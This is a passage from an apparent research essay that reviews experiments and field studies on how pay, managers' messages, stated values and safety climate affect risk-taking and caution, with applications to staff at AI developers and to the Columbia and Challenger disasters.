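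Changing pay is expensive, so a manager might instead try to encourage exploration by making failure feel less important. Matthewes, Nassar and Zihlmann (2022), in *Fostering innovation*, tested a version of this with the lemonade game in Strasbourg, mostly on students. Everyone kept half the profits from all 20 rounds. After every third round up to the twelfth, some players had to describe and justify their strategy, which was supposed to draw their attention away from the profits they might lose. This did not make them explore more, and Matthewes and colleagues concluded that it put innovation at risk. The players knew that nobody would read their reports during the game, so this was a much weaker intervention than a message from a boss who decides on promotions. But shifting attention away from the profits did not change a player's financial risk.

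### Loan officers paid for volume or for quality

An engineer who signs off a release is in a position more like a loan officer's than a lemonade player's. A lemonade player who fails loses part of a small payment, while a loan officer who approves a bad loan loses the bank's money, and the bank cannot easily tell how carefully the officer read the application. *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2015) studied experienced loan officers from commercial banks in India, who assessed real loan applications in a controlled setting. They made 14,675 decisions, covering about $88 million of credit.

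Cole and colleagues varied how they paid the officers. A volume scheme rewarded every loan an officer approved. A milder scheme, the baseline, rewarded an approval only if the borrower repaid. The strongest scheme rewarded good loans and penalised defaults.

Officers on the volume scheme approved more loans of lower average quality, which reduced profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan size compared with the baseline. Officers who faced a penalty examined applications more carefully, caught more bad loans and raised profit per loan by up to 3.5% of the median loan size. They approved only slightly fewer loans, although the usual worry about punishing mistakes is that people will refuse everything. It probably helped that the job was familiar and the officers had a known way to tell good applications from bad ones. Manso's argument against punishing failure concerns people trying something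 new.

Officers on the volume scheme still refused some loans, even though only approvals earned a reward. Cole and colleagues attribute this to the officers' concern for their careers and reputations. They think such concerns are stronger at work than in an experiment, so officers may resist a bad bonus scheme somewhat more in their jobs than they did here. Some officers were more conscientious than others under every scheme, but personality made little difference to how strongly they responded to money. An employer who hires careful people therefore can't assume that a volume bonus will leave them unaffected.

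Two changes to the pay schemes are relevant to companies that pay staff in shares. When Cole and colleagues delayed the payments by three months, their measures of loan officers' screening effort fell by 5% to 14%. The delay also reduced the harm done by paying for loan volume, so it weakened both good and bad incentives and did not by itself make officers more prudent. In the second change, officers stood to lose more of their own money on a bad loan, much as if they owned part of it. They screened harder and lent more conservatively, but profits improved only moderately.

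Besides approving or refusing each loan, the officers rated its credit risk for the bank's internal use. Most worryingly, Cole and colleagues found that officers rated the same loans as significantly less risky when the volume scheme encouraged them to approve. The difference was up to 0.3 standard deviations, whatever the quality of the loan. The ratings still predicted default under each scheme, but a bank that switched to volume pay could end up with a worse set of loans that looked safer in its own records.

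This goes beyond the multitask problem because the bank did measure risk, and the bonus distorted the measure. Cole and colleagues' evidence does not settle whether officers deliberately exaggerated their ratings or came to believe them. The remedy would depend on the answer, since a penalty for lying does not correct an honest but biased judgement.

Cole and colleagues deliberately left the multitask problem out of their experiment. The officers only screened applications and did not look for customers, sell other products or get to know borrowers, so the experiment could not show whether a penalty for defaults would make an officer neglect those duties.

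### When managers' messages did more than bonuses

In all of these experiments pay changed what people did, and the only attempt to change behaviour without it failed. Brandts and Cooper (2005) found something different in *It's What You Say Not What You Pay*. They set up 86 "firms" of four employees each in laboratories in Cleveland and Barcelona. In most firms, another participant acted as manager.

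Every round, each employee chose how many hours to work hard: 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40. The firm's output depended only on the lowest choice, as on an assembly line that moves at the pace of its slowest worker. Game theorists call this a weak-link game. With E for an employee's own effort, M for the lowest effort in the firm and B for the bonus rate, an employee earned

200 − 5E + B·M

and the manager earned

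100 + (60 − 4B)·M

For the first ten rounds, Brandts and Cooper fixed the bonus rate at 6, its lowest level, and the managers could only watch. Each employee earned 240 if all four chose to work 40 hours, and 200 if all chose 0. But anyone who chose 40 while a colleague chose 0 earned nothing. An employee who went from 0 to 10 hours would lose 50 if even one colleague stayed at 0, and gain 10 if all three joined her. To break even on average, she would have to be about 94% sure that each colleague would join. By the tenth round, the lowest effort had reached zero in 77 of the 86 firms.

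The managers then took over for up to 20 rounds, and each could set the bonus rate anywhere from 6 to 15. Some could only set the rate, some could also write messages to their employees, and in a third set of firms the employees could write back. In a few firms, a computer set the bonus instead.

| Human-managed firms | Number | Average bonus rate | Average lowest effort | Manager's average profit |
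|---|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 28 | 9.3 | 4.2 | 183 |
| Manager writes to employees | 27 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 376 |
| Both can write | 21 | 9.9 | 20.1 | 446 |

Managers who could send written messages did much better than those who could not, while offering almost the same bonus. Brandts and Cooper classified the messages and estimated how each kind affected the manager's profit in that round. A plain request for more effort raised profit by about a third, as did a remark drawing attention to the bonus, usually implying that it was generous. Pointing out that everyone would gain from more effort added about 19%. Raising the bonus rate by one point slightly reduced profit on average. Even in firms where the lowest effort had just been zero, it added less than 6%. In the version published in 2007, Brandts and Cooper still conclude that communication is the more effective tool for getting organisations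 out of such traps.

Judging by profit puts bonuses at a disadvantage, because the manager pays for them, while messages are free. Increases in the bonus did raise effort, but not by enough to cover their cost. A generous bonus in a manager's first round in charge was also associated with higher effort for the rest of the game. The estimates for particular messages are less secure than the comparison between firms with and without messages, because managers chose what to write, and those who wrote clear requests may have been better managers in other ways too. Messages from the manager alone also made much less difference in Barcelona than in Cleveland. Only seven Barcelona firms had such messages, and the lowest effort in each firm averaged 4.9, compared with 3.5 in firms without messages. In Cleveland, the averages were 15.4 and 5.1. Brandts and Cooper attribute the difference between the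 cities to what managers wrote, so letting managers send messages was clearly not enough by itself.

### Coordination problems and conflicts between goals

This result is good evidence that leaders' words can change behavior when employees already share the leader's goal but can't be sure of one another. In the weak-link game, each employee would gladly have worked 40 hours, as the manager wanted, if she could rely on the others, but she had no way of knowing that she could. A message that all four read at the same time gave each a reason to expect effort from the rest. An employee who expected that effort had no reason to cut back. With the bonus at 6 and everyone else working 40 hours, dropping to 30 would have lowered her earnings from 240 to 230.

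If the bonus rate were instead 4 and all four employees chose 40, each would earn 160, but an employee who cut back to 30 would earn 170. She would do better by cutting back even if she trusted her colleagues completely. A manager who asked her to stay at 40 would be asking her to act against her own interest, and any trust the request created would soon disappear. Brandts and Cooper excluded bonus rates this low for this reason. Their managers therefore never had to persuade employees to act against their own interest, and the most effective messages appealed to money that the employees could already earn.

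The engineer in the multitask problem faces this kind of conflict, because safety work costs her part of her bonus whatever her colleagues do.

Safety work at an AI developer could involve either problem. Suppose four teams share a computer system, and an intruder can get in if any one of them has weak security. Each team would spend a week improving security if the other three did, but sees little point in doing it alone. A chief executive who tells all four to do it next week may solve the problem without paying anyone. But if one team would lose a large bonus by missing its launch date that week, it will probably ignore the announcement, and the other three will have wasted their effort. To tell the two problems apart, a leader can ask whether employees would take a precaution if they were certain that their colleagues would. If so, a clear public request may be enough; otherwise, the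 leader has to change the reward or impose a rule.

The managers' success may also depend partly on how short the game was. Brandts and Cooper report that suggesting employees were well paid helped, but that managers did not actually have to pay them especially well. That may work on strangers for 20 rounds, but employees who stay for several years can compare their pay with what other companies offer, and may stop believing the person who told them it was generous.

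### Reminding bankers of their profession

Leaders also try to influence behaviour by telling employees what sort of people they are. In the best-known experiment on this idea, *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked bankers to report the results of coin tosses, with money at stake, after reminding some of them of their profession. Nobody could check an individual's report, but a fair coin wins about half the time, so a group that claims many more wins almost certainly includes people who lied. The bankers who had been reminded of their profession claimed more wins than those who had not.

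Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran similar tests in other banks and countries and did not find the effect. The original bank may have had an unusual culture, or the original result may have been partly luck. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat "banking culture" as one thing that makes people dishonest, and the same caution applies to claims about the culture of AI companies in general. The experiments also measured lying about coin tosses, which is quite different from accepting a risk of harm to others.

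### Large shareholdings and rare, severe failures

An AI researcher may hold shares worth far more than any payment in these experiments. Ederer and Manso suggest that a company could reproduce their tolerant scheme with share grants that grow with an executive's time at the firm regardless of performance, or with the long-vesting options Manso had proposed. A researcher with such a grant loses little by failing early and gains if she succeeds later, so the lemonade result suggests that she will explore more. This applies only if she expects to keep her job. If dismissal would cost her millions of dollars in unvested shares, the threat may discourage her far more than it did players with a few dollars to lose, but none of these experiments tested a loss that large.

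Like the shareholders in Shavell's model, the researcher has a financial reason to care about harm to outsiders only as far as her company pays for it. Her position differs from that of the loan officers, who became more careful when they bore part of the loss on particular loans they were responsible for. Suppose she owns 0.01% of a company worth $500 billion, a stake of $50 million. If a release harms outsiders by $10 billion and the company pays for all of it, her stake loses $1 million. If victims cannot prove their case and the share price holds, she loses nothing. A successful launch that adds 3% to the company's value raises her stake by $1.5 million.

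Rare failures also make it hard to copy the penalty that worked on loan officers. A bank sees enough defaults to judge an officer's work. If a careful team had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with each release, and a careless team had twice that, then after 100 releases the careful team would have about a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless team about an 82% chance. A manager who rewarded clean records would usually reward both teams. And if a disaster did happen, no penalty on an employee could come close to matching the harm.

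The company would have to reward something it can observe earlier, such as a completed test or a written risk assessment. If the people who write the assessment also gain from the launch, they may judge the same model to be safer than they would on a fixed salary, much as the loan officers inflated their ratings. Recorded risk could then fall even as staff become less cautious. The company would be able to detect this by having someone with no stake in the launch assess a sample of the same models, just as Cole and colleagues compared ratings of the same loans under different pay.

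None of these experiments measured whether people will report a danger or object to a decision when doing so might harm them. The closest evidence is the advice that employees sent their managers in the weak-link game. One employee, whose manager only adjusted the bonus, wrote "Send us some messages", and Brandts and Cooper found that such advice helped firms recover. But the managers could not tell which employee had written which message, and could not dismiss anyone. An engineer who objects to a launch usually has to give her name, and the person she objects to can affect whether her shares vest.

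## Company records on pay, research funding and stated values

Executives in company records have far more at stake than participants in laboratory experiments, but their pay was not assigned at random. If companies whose chief executives hold many stock options take bigger risks, that pattern could have several explanations. The options may have caused the risk-taking, the board may have granted them because it wanted someone to pursue risky projects the company already had, or people who like taking risks may have sought out employers that pay in options.

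To test whether pay affects risk-taking, researchers can look for a natural experiment, in which pay changed for reasons unrelated to how much risk the company wanted, and check whether risk changed afterwards. This is better than comparing companies that look alike on everything researchers measure, because they rarely measure an executive's taste for risk. The usual weakness of a natural experiment is that something else may have changed at the same time.

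### Vega and delta

Most studies of executive pay measure its convexity by vega. Vega is how much an executive's shares and options gain in value when the volatility of the share price (the typical size of its swings over a year) rises by one percentage point. A related measure, delta, is how much they gain when the share price rises by 1%.

If a share costs $100 and has a volatility of 30%, an option to buy it for $100 in four years' time is worth $23.58 by the standard Black–Scholes formula, ignoring interest and dividends. If volatility rises to 31%, the option is worth $24.34. An executive with 100,000 of these options therefore has a vega of about $76,000. Her delta is about $62,000. An executive with 100,000 ordinary shares has a delta of $100,000 and a vega of zero. If the options had a strike price of $10, they would behave almost exactly like shares, with hardly any vega.

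A high vega gives an executive a reason to want larger swings in the share price. A high delta ties more of her wealth to that price, so if she dislikes risk she may want smaller swings. A new option grant usually raises both, and theory alone cannot determine which effect is stronger.

### A disagreement about stock options

Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006) found in *Managerial incentives and risk-taking* that companies took more risks when their chief executives' wealth was more sensitive to stock volatility (vega), after controlling for its sensitivity to the stock price (delta). These companies spent relatively more on research and development and less on plant and equipment, concentrated on fewer lines of business, and borrowed more.

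Risk also influenced pay, as companies with riskier policies tended to give their executives pay with more vega and less delta. Coles and colleagues allowed for this by using simultaneous equations, which estimate the effects of pay on risk and of risk on pay together. Separating the two effects requires a factor that influences pay and affects risk only through pay. If an executive's unmeasured overconfidence shapes both her contract and her decisions, the estimate will still be wrong. Coles and colleagues claimed to have found a "strong causal relation", but this depends on assumptions they could not fully check with their data.

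A change in American accounting rules offered a way around this problem. Before 2005, companies could report the cost of an option as the amount by which the share price exceeded the strike price on the day they granted it. Most set the two prices equal, so the reported cost was zero. A new standard, FAS 123R, required them to report the option's estimated value. In the example above, the reported cost of 100,000 options would have risen from zero to $2.36 million. The rule raised the reported cost of options without changing companies' reasons for encouraging risk.

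*Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* (Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu, 2012) used this change to test whether less convex pay leads to less risk-taking. Options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' total pay. Vega fell significantly, while delta changed only modestly, because companies replaced much of the option pay with bonuses, restricted shares and long-term awards. If vega had been driving risk-taking, companies should have become more cautious. Hayes and colleagues found little sign of this in investment, borrowing or firm risk.

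They also asked why companies had granted so many options. The companies that faced the largest accounting charges cut their options most. The cuts were generally unrelated to research spending and other characteristics that might make risk-taking valuable to a company. This is good evidence that accounting had encouraged the use of options, but it doesn't show whether the options changed executives' behaviour. Options may affect how much risk an executive takes even if the board granted them to make the accounts look better.

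### What newer studies add

Shue and Townsend (2017) pointed out two problems with using the accounting change as an experiment. First, companies that cut options often gave executives more shares at the same time, and many of these shares vested only if the company met a performance target. Much like options, such shares pay nothing below the target and more above it. Second, the rule applied to every company at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

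*How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, by Shue and Townsend, uses the timetable of option grants to isolate their effect. Some boards give a chief executive options of the same value each year for a cycle of about two years, then move to a higher value when the next cycle starts. Shue and Townsend predicted the start of each new cycle from the length of the last one, so that a board's decision to renegotiate early could not distort the result. If a company's risk jumped in the years when a larger grant was due, and the due dates differed between companies, the grant was the most likely cause.

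The second test used executives whose boards granted them the same number of options each year. The value of such a grant rises with the share price, which depends partly on how the whole industry is doing. Executives whose boards fixed the value of their options were the comparison group, because a rising market did not make their grants worth more.

Both tests gave similar results. A 10% increase in new options raised share price volatility by 2.8% to 4.2%. Most of the increase came from extra borrowing, which magnifies the gains and losses on a company's shares. Shue and Townsend found a modest effect on investment that was generally too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

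Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang (2023), in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, studied the same accounting change with a different measure of risk. They objected to share-price volatility because it changes with market conditions that managers cannot control, and because it is used to calculate vega. They treated each company as a collection of businesses and estimated each business's risk from the share prices of companies that operated only in its industry. They compared companies whose option grants had been costly with companies that the accounting change hardly affected.

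Risk fell by about 8% at the heavily affected companies relative to the others. Executives opened safer lines of business and closed riskier ones, but total investment changed little, so spending figures alone would not have shown the shift. Because the safer businesses also had poorer growth prospects, Carline and colleagues concluded that the executives were protecting themselves at shareholders' expense.

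*The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk Management* reports that after the same rule change, oil and gas companies that had paid their chief executives in options hedged against falling prices much more than similar companies that had not paid them this way. Hedging is a useful measure because managers choose it directly.

These studies make it hard to argue that option pay has no effect on risk. They do not fully settle the disagreement, because they measure different things and because Carline and colleagues list several earlier papers in which executives with more options or a higher vega became more cautious. Probably, options moderately increase risk-taking on average, and executives take the extra risk in whatever way is easiest for them. In Shue and Townsend's study, they mostly did so by having their companies borrow more. An engineer who holds options cannot decide how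 much her employer borrows, so that result is little evidence of how share awards affect staff at an AI developer.

All these measures also concern risk to the company and its shareholders. Carline and colleagues' method detects a move from one industry to another, so a company with a single line of business would show no change even if it tested its products carelessly. Share-price volatility reflects harm to people outside the company only if investors expect the company to pay for it.

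### Longer grants and more forgiving reviews

In 1980, the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third project anyway. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for it. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended abruptly if the project had failed.

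Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) tell this story in *Incentives and Creativity* and suggest that such defiance may be unusual if incentives matter. They compared scientists on NIH grants with investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation whose terms resemble the contract in Manso's model. A typical NIH grant paid for a defined project for three years, and the money stopped if the agency did not renew the grant. HHMI usually appointed people for five years and let them change direction. If it did not renew an appointment, it kept paying for two more years while the scientist looked for other funding.

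HHMI also urged its investigators to take risks, so Azoulay and colleagues checked whether its decisions matched its advice. HHMI ended about 16% of appointments at the first review and 28% of the remainder at the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but the number of publications made no detectable difference at the first, which is consistent with HHMI's promise to tolerate early failure.

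Because HHMI chose scientists who were already outstanding, Azoulay and colleagues needed similar scientists to compare them with. They started with 73 investigators whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes who still depended mainly on grants such as the NIH's. They estimated each scientist's chance of being appointed by HHMI from earlier highly cited papers, previous NIH funding, sex, degree, career stage and type of laboratory. They then dropped 49 people who had no good match in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

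They then gave more weight to the prize winners who looked most like HHMI investigators. For example, a prize winner with a 50% estimated chance of appointment counted nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Their preferred method compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date, which also removes any fixed difference in talent. It gave these estimates:

| Papers, ranked by citations | Effect of HHMI appointment on number published |
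|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Top 25% | +31% |
| Top 5% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +97% |
| Bottom 25% | +17%, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

The effect was largest for the most influential papers. The two groups performed about equally well for the first three years after appointment, so a funder who judged the scheme after two years would have seen no benefit. The investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years.

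If HHMI investigators were taking more risks, they should also have failed more often. Azoulay and colleagues counted a paper as a "hit" if it ranked higher for citations than anything the scientist had written before the appointment date, and as a "flop" if it ranked lower than all of that earlier work. HHMI investigators had about 35% to 43% more hits and about a third more flops than the weighted comparison group. Azoulay and colleagues stress the increase in flops because merely picking brilliant people would not be expected to cause it.

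The evidence on flops is weaker than the evidence on hits. The same methods show that HHMI investigators published about a quarter more papers overall than the prize winners, so much of the increase in flops could have come simply from writing more. Before any statistical adjustment, both groups averaged about 3.5 flops per scientist. The subjects they studied provide better evidence of exploration. Keyword overlap between earlier and later papers was about 10% lower for HHMI investigators than for the prize winners.

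The comparison cannot rule out that HHMI's judges recognised people who were about to try something new. Candidates had to be nominated by their universities, so adventurous scientists were less likely to select themselves into the scheme. HHMI investigators also had more money, and they did not publish more papers per dollar. The study also cannot separate the effect of long appointments from the effects of freedom to change projects and detailed advice from eminent reviewers. It supports the combination of terms that Manso recommended, for very able scientists whose failures were mostly papers that few people cited.

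### Advertised values

A company can list values on its website at almost no cost. In *The value of corporate culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) examined the 2011 websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, and found that 85% advertised some values. Innovation and related terms such as creativity appeared on 80% of the sites, and integrity and respect on 70% each.

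Companies that advertised integrity were not detectably more profitable than others, had no higher Tobin's q (the ratio of a company's market value to the value of its assets), and faced class-action lawsuits about as often. Their customers were more satisfied, perhaps because companies write about their values partly for customers. *The Value of Corporate Values*, a 2011 draft by the same economists, reported that the values companies advertised were uncorrelated with those of their employees, and even with those of their managers.

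Guiso and colleagues then used employee surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Their sample covered 679 companies, with a median of 244 respondents at each. Employees rated statements from 1 to 5, including "Management's actions match its words". Ratings of that statement roughly measure whether a company's priorities in practice match its stated ones.

Among listed companies, those whose employees rated them higher for integrity also had a higher Tobin's q. But employees who are content for some other reason, such as good pay, may agree with every favourable statement in a survey, which psychologists call a halo effect. Guiso and colleagues tried to remove this effect by adjusting for answers to a statement that should have little to do with integrity.

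The results depended heavily on which statement was used for adjustment. After adjusting for "This is a physically safe place to work", a company one standard deviation higher on integrity had a Tobin's q 0.19 standard deviations higher. After adjusting for "I can be myself around here" instead, the figure was 0.47. The link between integrity and profit margins was statistically clear only with the second adjustment. The link between integrity and applicants per job was negative with the first adjustment and positive with the second.

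The direction of causation is also uncertain. A prosperous company can keep its promises more easily than one that has to cut jobs, so success may improve employees' view of their managers. The companies had also applied to appear in a ranking of good employers, so they were probably not typical. Guiso and colleagues say that only a field experiment could convincingly show that integrity improves performance.

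Integrity in this sense means matching words with actions, so managers who promise to launch products quickly, and do so, would deserve a high rating even if they were not cautious. The survey is evidence that it matters whether employees believe their managers, whatever the managers have promised.

Employees of listed companies rated their managers' integrity 0.21 standard deviations lower than employees of similar private companies did. Guiso and colleagues suggest that investors undervalue a reputation for integrity, so managers who watch the share price have less reason to protect that reputation. However, they had surveys from before and after a stock-market listing for only two companies, and integrity ratings fell sharply at one and rose slightly at the other.

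### Official values and employees' reviews

Sull, Turconi and Sull (2020), in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, compared companies' official values with what employees wrote on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers. Of 531 large organisations in their ranking, 444 had published official values. The ranking covered nine values and drew on more than 1.2 million reviews.

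Sull and colleagues gave each value more weight if a company listed fewer of them. Charles Schwab, a stockbroker, named innovation as one of four values, so innovation received a weight of 25%. Quicken Loans, a mortgage lender, named it as one of 19, so it received 5%. A company's employee score for a value was how often reviews that mentioned the value described it positively. The researchers ranked companies within their industries on both measures and correlated the two rankings.

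All nine correlations were very weak. For collaboration, customer focus, execution and diversity they were slightly negative, so companies that emphasised these values tended, if anything, to score worse on them. Sull and colleagues summarise this as no correlation, but their notes show that the correlations for agility, innovation and respect were positive and statistically significant. With 444 companies, a correlation of only about 0.12 is enough to pass the stricter significance test that agility and innovation passed. A correlation of that size accounts for about 1.5% of the differences between companies, so a job applicant would learn very little from the official list.

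Reviews are a poor measure of what happens inside a company. People choose whether to write them, and those who are angry or about to leave may be more likely to. The score also leaves out reviewers who do not mention a value. A company where 20 reviewers mention integrity and 10 of them praise it scores 50%, whether it has 100 reviews or 10,000. Random error in such scores pushes correlations towards zero, so official values may match behaviour somewhat better than the study found.

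Companies also choose their official values for a reason, which creates the same selection problem as executive pay. Deutsche Bank's published values included integrity, and the bank linked them to restoring the trust it had lost in the financial crisis. If companies tend to advertise values they are short of, the statements could do some good and still show no correlation with employees' reviews. To test this, a researcher would have to follow companies before and after they adopted a value.

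The scandals that Sull and colleagues mention show at least that a published value offers little protection. Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Barclays listed ethics or integrity in the years before their wrongdoing became public. Boeing listed integrity, quality and safety.

### When leaders ask for one thing and pay for another

Company records only partly support the claim that rhetoric fails when incentives contradict it. They support the view that published values are a poor guide to how a company behaves, but they do not show that contradictory incentives are the reason. Neither Guiso and colleagues nor Sull and colleagues compared each company's values with its bonuses or promotions, and the studies of option pay did not record what executives told their staff about risk. Employees may ignore a list of values because they are paid to act differently, or because they have never read it.

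A direct test would need companies that make the same statement but reward different things. Suppose 100 companies all say safety comes first, but half pay large bonuses for meeting launch dates. If the statement was associated with more careful testing only at the companies without those bonuses, that would be good evidence that the bonuses were cancelling the statement's effect. The multitask model predicts this pattern. If the statement made no difference in either group, the problem would be the statement itself rather than the bonuses.

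Website values are also the kind of formal statement that Schein ranked last among leaders' tools, so their failure is weak evidence about stronger forms of communication. HHMI encouraged its scientists to take risks and also gave them long appointments and lenient first reviews, and they explored more. Nobody has compared them with scientists who got the same encouragement with three-year grants and strict renewals, so how much the encouragement contributed is unknown.

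## Safety surveys and accident inquiries in hazardous industries

A supervisor's daily instructions are a stronger form of communication than a list of values on a website. Dov Zohar, a psychologist at the Technion in Israel, built his theory of safety climate around these instructions. In his view, workers learn which behaviour their managers will reward by watching what happens when safety and output conflict. They want to know, for example, whether meeting a deadline matters more than following the safety rules (Zohar, 2014).

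Zohar and Luria (2005) give the example of a supervisor who tells workers to ignore certain safety procedures whenever production falls behind. The priorities his crew learns from him differ from those in the company's procedures, and may differ from those the next crew learns. One company can therefore have several safety climates, much as Schein thought it could have several subcultures.

### An experiment on supervisors' conversations

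*Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate* (Zohar and Polachek, 2014) tested this theory at a company that builds large metal structures. The researchers randomly divided its 26 team supervisors into two groups of 13. Research assistants phoned seven to nine workers in each team at random times of day and asked them to rate how important safety, speed and teamwork had seemed to their supervisor in their last conversation with him.

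Each supervisor in the experimental group then saw his team's average ratings and the average for the other supervisors in his group. He discussed them with a graduate student for 30 to 45 minutes and set himself targets. The researchers repeated the process six weeks later. The other 13 supervisors got no feedback until the project ended.

| Average score | Feedback group, before → after | Control group, before → after |
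|---|---|---|
| Importance of safety in last conversation (1–3) | 1.84 → 2.78 | 1.68 → 1.89 |
| Importance of speed in last conversation (1–3) | 2.27 → 1.41 | 2.38 → 2.32 |
| Safety climate (1–5) | 3.32 → 3.93 | 3.19 → 3.29 |
| Workers' own safety behaviour (1–5) | 2.81 → 3.20 | 2.75 → 2.93 |
| Workload (1–5) | 2.75 → 2.37 | 2.73 → 2.64 |
| Safety audit (1–10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The audit scores are the best evidence here, because two outside consultants gave them without knowing which group each team was in. The other scores came from workers who knew their company was running a safety project, which may be why reported safety behaviour improved a little in the control group too.

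The study was small. One supervisor declined to take part because he was about to retire, and moving him to the control group slightly weakened the randomisation. At least one set of figures also looks wrong, because Zohar and Polachek report average teamwork ratings as low as 0.77 on a scale that started at 1.

Managers never saw individual supervisors' results, so they could not reward or punish supervisors for them. An earlier experiment, *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002), had given section managers the same feedback as the supervisors below them. The later result suggests that supervisors will change how they talk without this pressure from their managers, at least for three months and at a company whose manufacturing manager had publicly backed the project.

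Zohar and Polachek wanted the feedback to lead supervisors to discuss safety and production together, for example by mentioning the safety rule most relevant to the production problem at hand. When a supervisor only adds a general reminder to be careful at the end of a conversation about deadlines, workers have to guess whether safety or the deadline matters more. Workers may also have taken the new conversations as a sign of what would be rewarded.

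Zohar and Polachek measured neither injuries nor output. Workers reported a lighter workload, and supervisors put less emphasis on speed, so the company may have produced less. If it did, senior managers might later have pressed the supervisors to go back to their old habits. The final questionnaires came six to eight weeks after the feedback ended, which is too early to tell whether that happened.

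### Correlations between safety climate and accidents

Most studies of safety climate compare questionnaire scores with behaviour or accidents. Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues (2009), in *Workplace Safety*, combined the results of 90 studies, covering workplaces from hospitals to offshore oil platforms. After correcting for measurement error, they found these average correlations:

| | With safe behaviour | With accidents and injuries |
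|---|---|---|
| Individual's view of safety climate | 0.49 | −0.14 |
| Group's shared view of safety climate | 0.51 | −0.39 |
| Leadership | 0.31 | −0.16 |
| Individual's conscientiousness | 0.18 | −0.26 |
| Individual's safety knowledge | 0.61 | −0.11, too uncertain to distinguish from zero |

A correlation of −0.39 means differences in climate account for about 15% of the variation in accidents between groups. For individuals the figure is about 2%. Christian and colleagues think shared perceptions influence people more strongly than private ones. But luck largely determines whether a given worker gets hurt in a given year, and some of that luck averages out across a group, so the correlation would probably be stronger for groups even without that effect.

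A halo effect could also produce such correlations, if cheerful workers rate their managers highly and forget minor accidents. The group results are some evidence against this, because group climate correlated more strongly with accidents in medical or official records (−0.42) than with accidents that workers reported themselves (−0.21), although the second figure comes from only two samples.

These correlations don't show which came first, since only 12 of the 90 studies followed workplaces over time. Money could also explain them, because a company with plenty of it may have both better equipment and happier staff. Christian and colleagues tested a model in which a better climate improves workers' knowledge and motivation, these improve their behaviour, and safer behaviour prevents accidents. The model fitted the data acceptably, but a model with some of the causes and effects swapped might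 also fit. Even in their model, an individual's view of the climate had a total effect on accidents of only −0.10 standard deviations.

There is evidence for reverse causation. Beus and colleagues, in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, found that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries. Climate may still matter, as the experiment on supervisors suggests, but when survey scores improve, a manager should not expect accidents to fall by as much as the correlations imply.

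Most of these studies also counted injuries to the workers themselves. A welder has an obvious personal reason to listen when a supervisor takes safety seriously, which an engineer whose model might harm strangers lacks. The correlations don't show whether a good safety climate would make the engineer more careful about harm to those strangers.

### Why a low count of reported incidents can be a bad sign

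In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in eight hospital units. Units whose members rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly had higher rates of detected errors. She had expected units with better leaders and better relationships to make fewer errors.

Amy Edmondson, who later popularized the idea of psychological safety, suspected that the better-led units were just more willing to report mistakes. According to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*, a second researcher, who did not know her results or hypotheses, then interviewed and observed staff. Nurses in the two units that reported the most mistakes told him that mistakes were normal and that they were not afraid to tell the nurse manager about them. In Harvard Magazine's account, a nurse in one of the punitive units said that after an error she "was made to feel like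 a two-year-old".

The number of recorded errors equals the number made multiplied by the share recorded. Suppose hospital unit A makes 40 errors a month and records 10% of them, while unit B makes 20 and records 80%. Unit A would record 4 errors and unit B would record 16, although unit A makes twice as many. If a better manager cut unit A's errors to 30 and raised the share recorded to 50%, its recorded errors would rise from 4 to 15. A hospital that paid managers for low counts would penalise this manager even though the unit had improved.

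Edmondson had no perfect count of errors, so her study cannot show that the open units were safer. Her sample of eight units was also very small. But under-reporting is well documented elsewhere. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that workers may fail to report up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses, for reasons such as fear of discipline or of losing a valued incentive. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Production often takes priority over safety*, Zohar advises companies not to make "zero injuries" their goal, because a company can go years without an incident and still have poor safety practices.

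An AI developer that reports more incidents than its rivals may be more careless or just more candid. It could find out more by having outsiders search a random sample of its logs for unreported incidents. If they found very few, a low number of reported incidents would be reassuring.

### Columbia and the effect of a deadline

Disasters are too rare at any one company to show up in correlations like these, so most of what researchers know about how organisations cause them comes from inquiries. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the shuttle's left wing. The damaged wing let in hot gas when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

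NASA's design requirements did not allow debris to hit the shuttle, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that foam had come off on more than 80% of the flights for which it had usable images. Because those shuttles had all returned, managers came to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had described the same process in her 1996 book on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Hot gas had repeatedly damaged rubber seals in the booster rockets of Challenger and other shuttles. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, concluded that it left an acceptable safety margin, and used that conclusion as the starting point for judging the next case. Vaughan called this the "normalisation of deviance". In her account, managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed that the risk was acceptable, contrary to the popular story that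 they had knowingly broken the rules and gambled with the astronauts' lives. Kroll and colleagues draw on her work to argue that ordinary conditions within an organisation can hide a known danger.

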